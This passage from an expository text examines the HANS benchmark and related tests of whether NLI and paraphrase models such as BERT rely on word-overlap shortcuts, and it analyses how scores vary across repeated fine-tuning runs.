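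The HANS pair "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived → The actors presented the doctors" has the same form. A person who says "entailment" here gives the same answer as the subsequence heuristic, but for a different reason. The person first parsed the sentence wrongly and has not completely discarded that parse, whereas the heuristic involves no parsing. A model's errors on this construction alone are therefore limited evidence that it uses the heuristic. The balance in the human scores could also hide a bias towards "entailment" on some constructions and away from it on others. The HANS paper reports human accuracy by label but not by construction, so this can't be checked.

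People misread passives too. The review *Good enough processing* cites readers who took the dog to be the biter in "The dog was bitten by the man". That misreading describes the more likely event, but HANS controls for plausibility, so its wrong readings do not have that advantage. Garden paths cannot explain BERT's errors on swapped subjects and objects either, because "The senators mentioned the artist" contains no temporary ambiguity.

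### Merging neutral and contradiction

The models choose among three labels, but HANS has only two, "entailment" and "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Recent papers still use this convention, including *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025).

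The procedure could misjudge a model that splits its probability between the two negative labels. If a model gave "entailment" a probability of 40%, "neutral" 35% and "contradiction" 25%, its answer would count as "entailment" even though the two negative labels total 60%. McCoy and colleagues found that adding the two negative probabilities together made little difference, because the models nearly always put more than 50% on a single label.

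*Right for the Wrong Reasons* also reports results for models trained on MNLI with the neutral and contradiction labels already merged. BERT then scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the non-entailed lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent cases, compared with 16%, 4% and 16% before. The 12-point drop on lexical overlap may have nothing to do with the labels, because that score varies a lot between runs. None of the models did well on the non-entailed cases after this change.

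### Artificial and repetitive sentences

HANS contains thousands of unnatural sentences, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". One of the 12 relative-clause patterns in the published code produces a hypothesis containing "the the". McCoy and colleagues chose templates because natural sentences would not have let them control plausibility or make sure that each pair tests one heuristic.

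The 1,000 pairs from one template are nearly the same question, so a score of 0% on swapped subjects and objects is a precise result about only one construction. The score for each heuristic averages only five non-entailed constructions, so it depends considerably on which five were chosen. Without the clauses under "if", for example, BERT's score on the non-entailed constituent pairs would drop from 16% to 8%. BERT did worse on subsequence pairs than on constituent pairs, although every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the subsequence constructions they chose may be harder.

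A related objection is that HANS is too unlike the training data to be a fair test, since a model might do badly just because the input is unfamiliar. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) suggests this explanation for the low HANS scores of a new type of classifier. Sentences in the classifier's training set often had 20 or 30 word pieces, of which one or two overlapped, while HANS sentences are shorter and all but one or two of their word pieces overlap.

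But unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why nearly all the errors go in the same direction. Unfamiliar input could as easily lead a model to reject entailed pairs as to accept non-entailed ones, and BERT got 97% of the entailed pairs right. A model could also find the pairs unfamiliar and still be using the heuristics. A rule that works on most of the training data fails only on pairs that are rare in that data, so any test for it has to be unusual in some way.

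### Debatable labels

McCoy and colleagues merged the "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "non-entailment" partly because they could not always decide between the two. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" does not strictly rule out that the actor helped the judge, but it suggests that the actor did not, which fits the loose sense of "contradiction" in MNLI. The pair counts as non-entailment under either reading.

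Some HANS pairs labeled non-entailed could arguably count as entailed. One is "Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors". The label is right under the "definitely correct" standard in MNLI's instructions, but one could argue that the pair is entailed under the PASCAL standard of "most likely true". The template for verbs followed by a clause has a similar problem, because "knew" is one of its three verbs. Most people who read that the managers knew the secretary resigned would assume that the managers knew the secretary.

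Leaving out both constructions makes little difference, raising BERT's average on the non-entailed pairs from 12% to 13%. The labels for swapped subjects and objects and for passives are much less open to doubt, and BERT scored 0% on both. The linguists' 97% also suggests that few of the labels are in dispute.

### A general lean towards "entailment"

A low score on non-entailed HANS pairs does not by itself show that a model uses the heuristics, because a model that outputs "entailment" for any short, simple pair, whatever its words, would get the same scores. Low scores are still often taken as direct evidence of the heuristics. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, for instance, says that a model with a low score is "likely using these heuristics".

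Only about a third of the MNLI training pairs are entailed, so the data give a model no general reason to favor "entailment". When McCoy and colleagues merged the other two labels before training, "non-entailment" became the correct answer about two times out of three. The models still output "entailment" for nearly all of HANS. Something about the HANS pairs must trigger that answer, but it could be their length or simple wording rather than their overlap. HANS has no short, simple pairs with little overlap, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer → The banker danced", which are needed to tell these explanations apart.

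*Looking at the Overlooked* provides some evidence on this. It sorts sentence pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The figures are accuracies in percent for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model with the same design and more thorough pretraining.

| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
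| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to just under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |

BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs is 70 points lower in the first row than in the second. A rule that applies only when every hypothesis word appears in the premise would produce this drop. So would a difference in the kind of sentence, because non-entailed pairs with full overlap are very rare outside test sets like HANS and probably also differ from other pairs in length and style. The table makes a general bias towards "entailment" less likely, but it doesn't rule out a bias specific to HANS-like sentences.

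A model's bias toward one answer can also hide what it has learned. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports HANS scores for a model with 530 billion weights that was not fine-tuned on MNLI. Each prompt contained a pair to classify and, in some tests, solved examples. Without examples, the model strongly favored one of the two answers. With two examples it scored 70.2%, and with more examples and a different probability threshold for choosing between the answers it scored 78.6%. Moving the threshold can help only if the model already gives entailed and non-entailed pairs different probabilities.

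The same could be true of BERT. It might give "entailment" a probability of 99% on an entailed passive and 90% on a non-entailed one, and it would still mislabel every non-entailed passive. The HANS paper reports labels, not probabilities, so a score of 0% shows that BERT's labels did not reflect the difference between the two sentences, but not that the network failed to detect it.

A higher score on the non-entailed pairs does not by itself show that a model has stopped using the heuristics, because the model may just be answering "non-entailment" more often. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) compares several ways of making models rely less on overlap. One of them raised scores on the non-entailed pairs but significantly lowered them on the entailed pairs, as one would expect if it had mostly made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment".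 Another improved the non-entailed scores with little loss on the entailed pairs, which a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment" would not produce on its own.

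## Other tests of reliance on word overlap

The sentences in HANS are generated from 30 templates, so the models' errors on it might come from something peculiar to those templates. Researchers have built other tests, some of them before HANS, that use different sentences and different ways of making word overlap misleading. They usually built these tests because they distrusted standard test sets. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) concludes that these standard sets fail to separate models that match words from models that work out how the words combine.

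### Comparatives with reordered words

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, generated sentence pairs from comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". For each premise they wrote two hypotheses with the same words in a different order, one entailed by the premise and one contradicting it. They generated 14,670 pairs of each of three types.

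They tested InferSent, which uses an LSTM to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then compares the two lists. As a baseline, they tested a bag-of-words model, which averages the lists for the individual words and so ignores word order. After training on SNLI, InferSent scored 84.8% on the SNLI test set and the bag-of-words model scored 54.0%. The table gives both models' percentage accuracy on the comparisons.

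| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradictory hypothesis | Bag of words | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man. | The man is more cheerful than the woman. | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| More/less | The man is less cheerful than the woman. | The woman is less cheerful than the man. | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman. | The woman is not more cheerful than the man. | 49.0 | 45.2 |

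The bag-of-words model gives both hypotheses the same label, so it can get at most half of them right. Its 30% accuracy on the more/less type means it labelled about 40% of those pairs "neutral", which is never correct here.

InferSent scored 50% in the first two rows for different reasons. When the premise and hypothesis had the same words, it mostly output "entailment", as the lexical overlap heuristic would. In the more/less type, the hypothesis has a word that the premise lacks, and InferSent leaned towards "contradiction" regardless of word order. Dasgupta and colleagues trace this to SNLI, where 61% of the pairs with an antonym are contradictions. Overlap was one of several word-level cues, and a single new word could outweigh it.

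InferSent didn't ignore word order completely. On the "not" type, it output "entailment" more often for the contradictory pairs than for the entailed ones. The entailed hypotheses swap the man and the woman, so InferSent may have learned to treat reordering as evidence against entailment, which is incorrect for these pairs.

After retraining on SNLI plus 40,000 comparisons, InferSent classified more than 99% of new comparisons correctly, and its accuracy on SNLI stayed at 85%. The network could therefore learn the rule, but little in SNLI had required it to.

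### Adding "and true is true"

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, lowered the overlap instead. They first sorted 100 errors that an LSTM model had made on MNLI and attributed 29% of them to overlap. In some, the model predicted "entailment" for a hypothesis that shared many words with the premise but did not follow from it. In others, it predicted "neutral" for an entailed hypothesis that shared few words with the premise.

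To test reliance on word overlap, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. The phrase is always true, so adding it doesn't change whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators' labels for the new pairs matched the original ones 91% of the time. In a second test, meant to measure the effect of length, they added the phrase five times to the end of each premise.

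| Model (accuracy in percent, matched genres) | Original | Phrase after hypothesis | Phrase five times after premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked LSTMs | 74.2 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Stacked LSTMs with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| LSTM with attention | 71.3 | 53.7 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Plain LSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 48.0 |

All six models lost about ten points or more when the phrase followed the hypothesis. Wrong "neutral" answers also made up a larger share of their errors, rising from 35% to 86% for InferSent, for example. Naik and colleagues conclude that the models use shared words as a strong signal of entailment and default to "neutral" without it.

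They explain the drop in the last column the same way, but that explanation is harder to accept here. Adding a phrase to the premise doesn't change the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, yet three of the six models did worse here than when the phrase followed the hypothesis. For these older models, some of the drop probably comes from the strangeness of the added text.

The evidence is clearer for BERT. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned it on MNLI and ran the same tests. BERT scored 84% on the original pairs, 82% with the phrase added to the premise and 59% with the phrase added to the hypothesis. The odd text substantially lowered accuracy only when it added new words to the hypothesis. New words in an MNLI hypothesis often mean new information, and BERT apparently treated this phrase the same way, although it adds none.

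Naik and colleagues also built a high-overlap test by replacing one word of a sentence with an antonym, for example changing "I love the Cinderella story" to "I hate the Cinderella story". The six models got between 6% and 36% of these contradictions right. For the four stronger models, wrong "entailment" answers made up 86% of the errors on average. The overlap heuristics as HANS defines them do not apply to these pairs, because the second sentence contains a new word. The errors therefore suggest that models of this generation, at least, relied on a looser cue than full overlap.

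### Paraphrases with swapped words

Models also use word overlap as a shortcut in paraphrase detection. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset used to train models for this task, contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of the pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset of 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, many of which are not paraphrases.

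Zhang and colleagues made sentence pairs in two ways. In the first, a program tagged each word of a real sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, and then refilled the sentence with its own words in a new order. They used a language model to keep only the results that sounded about as natural as the original. This turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Most swaps changed the meaning, so they also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which mostly produced paraphrases. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

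Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the Quora pairs and tested them on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Quora test set | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, after adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
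| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT's 33.5% is only slightly better than the score of a model that always output "paraphrase".

In the last column, a model that always output "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, so the 67% for Decomposable Attention and ESIM may mostly reflect a switch to that answer. Such a switch alone can't explain BERT's 85%.

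Zhang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on the score threshold for calling a pair a paraphrase. It rises when a model scores true paraphrases above other pairs, and random scores would give about 31% here. BERT trained on Quora alone got 35%, so it had learned almost nothing that would separate paraphrases from other pairs, and changing the threshold would not have helped.

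### From full overlap to none

The tests so far use pairs whose overlap is either very high or artificially reduced. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar covered the whole range with ordinary pairs. They sorted all of SNLI into seven bands of overlap, the top three of which were discussed with HANS, and tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI. The table shows accuracy on entailed pairs minus accuracy on non-entailed pairs, in percentage points, calculated from their results. A positive number indicates a lean towards "entailment".

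| Overlap | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Full | +86 | +82 |
| 80% to just under 100% | +10 | +3 |
| 60% to just under 80% | −1 | +7 |
| 40% to just under 60% | −18 | −4 |
| 20% to just under 40% | −31 | −15 |
| Above 0 to just under 20% | −41 | −27 |
| None | −34 | −16 |

When word overlap was above zero but below 20%, BERT got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 56% of the entailed ones. Rajaee and colleagues call this tendency to predict "non-entailment" the reverse bias.

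The strong lean towards "entailment" occurs only at full overlap, so HANS tests the right cases for that error. But the lower half of the table contradicts the claim that the fault lies only in the full-overlap cases. The lean away from "entailment" is weaker, but it covers a much wider range of overlap and grows as overlap falls. This suggests that models use overlap as a graded cue, and that a model could score well on HANS without being tested on most of the range.

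The reverse bias may be partly due to the difficulty of the examples. "A couple sits in the grass → People are outside" is entailed with no shared words, and a model needs to know that grass is usually outdoors. An unsure model will often choose "neutral", which counts as correct on every non-entailed pair here because "neutral" and "contradiction" are both scored as non-entailment. In Naik and colleagues' test, the added phrase lowers the overlap without requiring more world knowledge, and the models still moved towards "neutral", which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

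Rajaee and colleagues then tested whether three known remedies for the overlap bias also reduce the reverse bias. The first was longer fine-tuning. The second was extra fine-tuning on about 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model had never learned, or had learned once and then forgotten. The third was a "product of experts", which combines the main model's predictions during training with those of a small, weak model, so that the main model gains little from learning the easy cues the weak model has already learned. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 29% to 33% with longer fine-tuning, 56% with the extra pairs and 62% with the product of experts, although the product of experts also cut its accuracy on entailed pairs from 99% to 72%. None of the three improved accuracy much on entailed pairs with low overlap.

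Rajaee and colleagues tested whether the extra fine-tuning on 66,000 pairs works because that set is rich in counterexamples to the heuristics. They removed all 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from it, and BERT still scored 50% on non-entailed HANS pairs, so most of the improvement remained. However, these models had already been trained on the 782 pairs in their first round of training on all of MNLI, so the experiment doesn't show that they would do as well without any training on such pairs.

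### A lean after 32 examples

Rajaee and colleagues also investigated where the bias comes from. They placed a blank between premise and hypothesis and had the pretrained BERT fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no", first without any training on the task and then after fine-tuning on a few examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over several samples for the fine-tuned models.

| Training examples | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
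|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 49.6 | 99.4 | 1.1 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100 | 0.1 |

After fine-tuning on 32 MNLI examples, BERT was still poor at MNLI but already answered "entailment" for nearly all of HANS. Only about 0.6% of MNLI pairs have full overlap, so a random sample of 32 would most likely contain none, and BERT could hardly have learned this tendency from them. It must have generalized from pairs with partial overlap, or from some other feature that HANS pairs share with entailed ones. The number of MNLI cases that support or contradict the heuristic therefore explains at most part of the tendency.

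Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the bias does not come from pretraining, because the untrained model did about equally well on both halves of HANS. This is a little too strong, because a model that scores 42% on MNLI barely does the task and so has no settled behaviour in which a bias could appear. Pretraining may also have made overlap unusually easy to connect to a label, which would explain why so few examples were enough to produce the bias.

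Balancing the small samples by overlap and label reduced reliance on word overlap in some cases, but not consistently. BERT classified 35% of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly with 64 balanced examples and 8% with 128.

### Whether low accuracy means missing knowledge

Delbari and Pilehvar question what a low score on such tests implies. They distinguish a fine-tuned model's encoder, which produces the list of 768 numbers for a sentence pair, from its classifier, which turns that list into a label. A model could fail on HANS because its encoder gives entailed and non-entailed pairs similar numbers, or because its classifier puts the boundary between labels in the wrong place.

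To tell these apart, they fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, froze the encoders, and fitted a new linear classifier to the correct labels of each test set. Like BERT's own classifier, the new one scores each label with a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. High accuracy means that flat boundaries can separate the labels. As a control, they fitted classifiers to randomly shuffled labels. The table gives the results for BERT in percent. SICK is a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs for testing how models combine word meanings.

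| Test set | Original classifier | New linear classifier | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| "and true is true" after hypothesis | 59.0 | 80.9 | 48.0 |
| Numerical reasoning (Naik and colleagues) | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |

Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that a model with low accuracy does not necessarily lack the knowledge a task requires. In their view, the encoder has learned what the task requires, but fine-tuning fits the classifier's boundaries only to MNLI, so they don't match what the encoder has learned. They add that the separation on HANS improved as they fine-tuned BERT on more of MNLI.

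The result shows that BERT's encoder represents differences that don't appear in its predicted labels. It is less clear that the encoder represents entailment, because the new classifier learns from the test set's own labels. HANS has only 30 templates, and in the subsequence part the entailed and non-entailed pairs come from different constructions. A classifier can therefore give the right label by recognising the construction, which requires some information about syntax but none about entailment. Shuffled labels don't control for this, because shuffling breaks the link between template and label.

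The numerical test has a similar weakness. Naik and colleagues made entailed hypotheses by changing a number and putting "more than" or "less than" before it. For contradictions, they either changed the number or added the phrase, but not both. For neutral pairs, they swapped the premise and hypothesis of an entailed pair. A classifier could assign all three labels by detecting which changes occurred, without comparing any numbers, so a score of 97% is weak evidence of numerical reasoning.

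The result on PAWS was different. A new linear classifier for a BERT model fine-tuned on the Quora pairs reached only 61%, against 57% with shuffled labels. This agrees with the low precision-recall figure that Zhang and colleagues found, and suggests that in paraphrase detection the encoder itself does not represent the needed distinction.

Delbari and Pilehvar also tested whether overlap causes the HANS errors. They cut MNLI to 235,000 pairs so that the three labels were equally common at every level of overlap, then fine-tuned BERT on this subset. Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 32% to 49%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 79%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model was no better at telling the pairs apart. They take this as evidence against overlap as the main cause. However, the gap between the two accuracies shrank from 65 points to 30, so the correlation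 between overlap and entailment in MNLI seems to account for a good part of the model's bias toward predicting entailment.

Their position is closer to that of McCoy and colleagues than it first appears. Both groups thought that BERT probably had syntactic information but did not apply it to inference, and they disagree largely over whether such unused information counts as knowledge.

### Comparing the tests

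| Test | Source of the sentences | Where the shortcut fails | Would it expose a model that had memorised HANS's templates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 30 templates | Non-entailed pairs, full overlap | No |
| Same-word comparatives | Templates | Contradictions, full overlap | Yes |
| "and true is true" | MNLI plus a fixed phrase | Entailed pairs, lowered overlap | No |
| PAWS | Quora and Wikipedia | Non-paraphrases, high overlap | Doesn't apply, as the task differs |
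| SNLI sorted by overlap | Photo captions and crowdworkers | Both ends of the range | Yes |

At full overlap, the tests give consistent results across different tasks, vocabularies and models. The SNLI result is the best answer to the objection that HANS is artificial, because people wrote the SNLI sentences. The BERT models got 29% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 13% of the non-entailed SNLI pairs with full overlap. Wrong labels may partly explain the 13%, as Rajaee and colleagues say they are more common in rare groups like this one.

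The "and true is true" test measures whether a model stops predicting "entailment" when new words are added, which HANS does not measure. A model could pass either test and fail the other, so we can't use a low score on this one to tell whether a high HANS score came from syntax or from memorised templates.

Comparative sentences can test whether a model trained on HANS-like examples has learned more than the templates, since HANS contains no comparatives. McCoy and colleagues used them this way on a BERT model they had trained on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like pairs. It did far better than ordinary BERT on short comparatives but only somewhat better on long ones. So the model had learned more than the templates, but what it learned worked best on sentences about as short as those in HANS.

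A test built from a fixed pattern stops being informative once the training data includes similar examples. Naik and colleagues trained the plain LSTM on MNLI plus a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis. Its accuracy on test pairs with that phrase rose from 51% to 69%, almost its normal MNLI score. On test pairs with "green is not red" instead, it scored 49%.

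## One hundred fine-tuning runs of the same model

The BERT scores in the HANS paper come from one fine-tuned copy of the model. To measure how much such scores depend on chance, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on the same MNLI pairs and tested every copy on MNLI and HANS.

### What differed between the runs

All 100 runs started from the same published BERT weights, used the code BERT's developers released, and made three passes over MNLI. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the classifier, which holds about 0.002% of the model's weights.

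Earlier researchers had found that networks with the same test score can generalise very differently, but they had shown this only on artificial tasks. In one study cited by McCoy and colleagues, 50 networks learned to replace symbols. All of them scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores on one harder test ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. The designers of such tasks had deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data. MNLI's crowdworkers also wrote almost no counterexamples to the overlap heuristics, though not on purpose.

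For the in-distribution test, McCoy and colleagues used the 9,815 matched pairs of the MNLI development set, which played no part in training.

### Agreement on MNLI

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. The gap between the best and the worst run is about 118 pairs out of 9,815.

The runs also agreed on individual pairs. On average, any two runs gave the same label, out of three, to 93.1% of the pairs. Two models that are each right 84% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on at most 73%. All 100 runs labelled 6,526 pairs correctly (66%) and 526 pairs incorrectly (5%), so the outcome depended on the run for only 28% of the pairs. Eight pairs split the runs exactly in half, including one with the premise "More than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries were present for the gathering" and the neutral hypothesis "152 judges and lawyers showed up".

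Some of the 526 pairs that every run got wrong have doubtful labels. For example, MNLI labels "58% of Columbia/HCA's beds are empty, said the report" as entailed, although the premise mentions no report. Others require counting or knowledge of the world. A few have high word overlap but are not labeled as entailment. In one of these, the premise says that a man named Ca'daan keeps his word to his mare, leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis is "Ca'daan kept his word to Gray Cloud and borrowed Whitebelly from his uncle."

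McCoy and colleagues take the difficulty of such pairs as further evidence for the lexical overlap heuristic. That would follow if the runs had predicted "entailment", but the correct label here is "contradiction", so the wrong predictions could also have been "neutral". The paper does not report which wrong label the runs predicted.

### The spread on HANS

On HANS the same 100 models differed widely, mostly in one of its six parts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

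| Part of HANS | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed: lexical overlap | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Entailed: subsequence | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Entailed: constituent | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Non-entailed: lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Non-entailed: subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Non-entailed: constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The runs have a standard deviation of 12 points on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, while on MNLI they all lie within 1.2 points of each other.

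The next table breaks the fourth row down by construction and adds the results of the single run in the HANS paper.

| Non-entailed lexical overlap pairs | HANS paper | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 39 | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
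| Passive | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The run in the HANS paper was below the mean on all five constructions. It scored 16% on the whole category, one standard deviation below the mean of 28%, which is somewhat low but not extreme. The paper's main conclusion holds up, since even the best of the 100 runs got only 55% of these pairs right, when guessing would give 50%. Its more specific results hold up less well. A reader would conclude from the paper's run that BERT never detects when a hypothesis swaps the subject and the object, but from the best run that it usually does.

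Passives are an exception among the lexical overlap pairs, because no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passive pairs right. The failure on passives therefore comes from the training recipe, while the 0% on swapped subjects and objects was partly due to chance.

Accuracy also varied between runs on some constructions outside the lexical overlap category. It ranged from 14% to 70% on clauses under "if" or "unless", about as widely as on the lexical overlap constructions. It ranged from 2% to 42% on clauses under verbs like "said", and from 0% to 35% on subsequence pairs with a prepositional phrase after the subject. The category averages hide this variation because each covers five constructions, including some that nearly every run failed. For instance, no run got more than 3% of the pairs joined by "or" right, or more than 2% of the pairs where a participle looks like the main verb.

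### Other models and test sets

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) looked for the same instability more broadly. They trained eight models ten times each on SNLI and MNLI together and tested them on 15 sets of NLI pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs for four of the models, in percent. The last two columns show results on stress tests by Naik and colleagues.

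| Model | MNLI (matched) | HANS (all pairs) | "and true is true" | Numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 49.9 ± 0.2 | 58.0 ± 1.5 | 21.0 ± 1.0 |
| BERT-base | 84.7 ± 0.2 | 62.3 ± 1.5 | 59.6 ± 0.9 | 39.0 ± 3.8 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 49.6 ± 4.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 ± 0.2 | 75.9 ± 1.0 | 63.1 ± 1.7 | 61.3 ± 5.3 |

Because chance has less effect on the average of a large test set, Zhou and colleagues rescaled the standard deviations by size before comparing them:

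relative instability = (SD on the test set / SD on MNLI) × √(size of the test set / size of MNLI)

On this measure, HANS was about 11 times as unstable as MNLI for BERT-base. Only two sets were less stable for that model, and both test numerical reasoning. The largest value for any model was 27, for RoBERTa-large on numerical reasoning. A harder subset of SNLI, made up of ordinary crowdsourced pairs, had a value of 0.95 for BERT-base, so it was no less stable than MNLI.

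The standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points for BERT-base on HANS as a whole, but 12 points on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in the 100-run study. Most of the difference comes from averaging. Those pairs are one sixth of HANS, so their 12 points add only about 2 points to the standard deviation of the total score. A single overall HANS score therefore hides most of the variation between runs.

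ESIM had the lowest and most stable HANS scores in the table. Every run labeled nearly every pair "entailment", which gives about 50% accuracy. A small standard deviation on a test like HANS can thus mean that all the runs failed in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also tested each model after every 500 training updates. Accuracy on MNLI rose smoothly, but accuracy on HANS and the numerical test fluctuated throughout training. Across these checkpoints, accuracies on MNLI and SNLI had a rank correlation above 0.95, but both correlated weakly with most of the special tests. Researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the highest MNLI accuracy, which is a poor predictor of which checkpoint does best on HANS.

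Selecting checkpoints on HANS itself didn't remove the instability either. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to pick the best checkpoint of each BERT-base run and tested it on the other 20%. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

### Splitting the variance of a score

A score can vary between runs because the model's answers to individual pairs are unstable or because many answers change together. Zhou and colleagues separate these two causes with a short calculation.

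Let *N* be the number of pairs in the test set, and let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a run labels pair *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. The accuracy of the run is the average of these values:

Acc = (1/*N*) Σ *C*ᵢ

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances of all its terms, where the covariance of a term with itself is its variance and each pair of different terms counts twice. Taking the factor 1/*N* out of the variance squares it, so

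Var(Acc) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ), with the last sum over all *i* < *j*

The Var(*C*ᵢ) term is the variance the score would have if the answers varied independently. The covariance term is positive if runs that get one pair right tend to get others right.

Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms for BERT-base. The table gives their square roots in percentage points, so they are on the same scale as the standard deviation.

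| Test set | Standard deviation of accuracy | From single answers | From covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On MNLI the two terms are about equally large. On HANS almost all of the variance comes from covariance.

### The 5,000 lexical overlap pairs

The formula shows how strange a standard deviation of 12 points is for a set of 5,000 pairs. If runs get pair *i* right with probability *p*ᵢ, then Var(*C*ᵢ) = *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). For a given average of the *p*ᵢ, the sum of these terms is largest when they are all equal. With an average of 0.28, independent answers would give a variance of at most

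0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000 ≈ 0.00004

The square root is 0.0063, or about 0.6 percentage points. The observed variance is 0.12² = 0.0144, roughly 360 times as large.

The answers don't need to be strongly correlated to produce this. Suppose every pair has the same probability of 0.28 and any two answers have a correlation of ρ. The formula then becomes

Var(Acc) = (0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000) × (1 + 4,999 ρ)

Setting this equal to 0.0144 gives ρ ≈ 0.07. A correlation of 0.07 between two answers would be hard to notice, but 5,000 examples give about 12.5 million pairs of answers, and their small covariances add up. Allowing for the different means of the five constructions raises the required correlation to about 0.08.

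A test of 14 unrelated questions with the same average difficulty would also give a standard deviation of 12 points. Generating more sentences from the same templates would not reduce the spread between runs, because each run's answers to the new sentences would be correlated with its answers to the old ones.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the correlations to the templates used to build such tests. Sentences from one template share their structure and much of their vocabulary, so a change in the model that affects one tends to affect the rest. When they plotted the correlations between HANS pairs, the strongly correlated pairs formed blocks that matched the templates. Rule-based programs also generated most of the test sets with the largest covariance.

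The two HANS pairs with the largest covariance are "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited → The author encouraged the lawyer", which is entailed, and "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager → The senators supported the manager", which is not. Their covariance is 0.278, the highest that ten runs can produce, which means that five runs got both pairs right and the other five got both wrong. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because HANS contains 450 million combinations of two pairs, and with only ten runs some will match perfectly by chance. The blocks and the total covariance are better evidence because they involve all the pairs at once.

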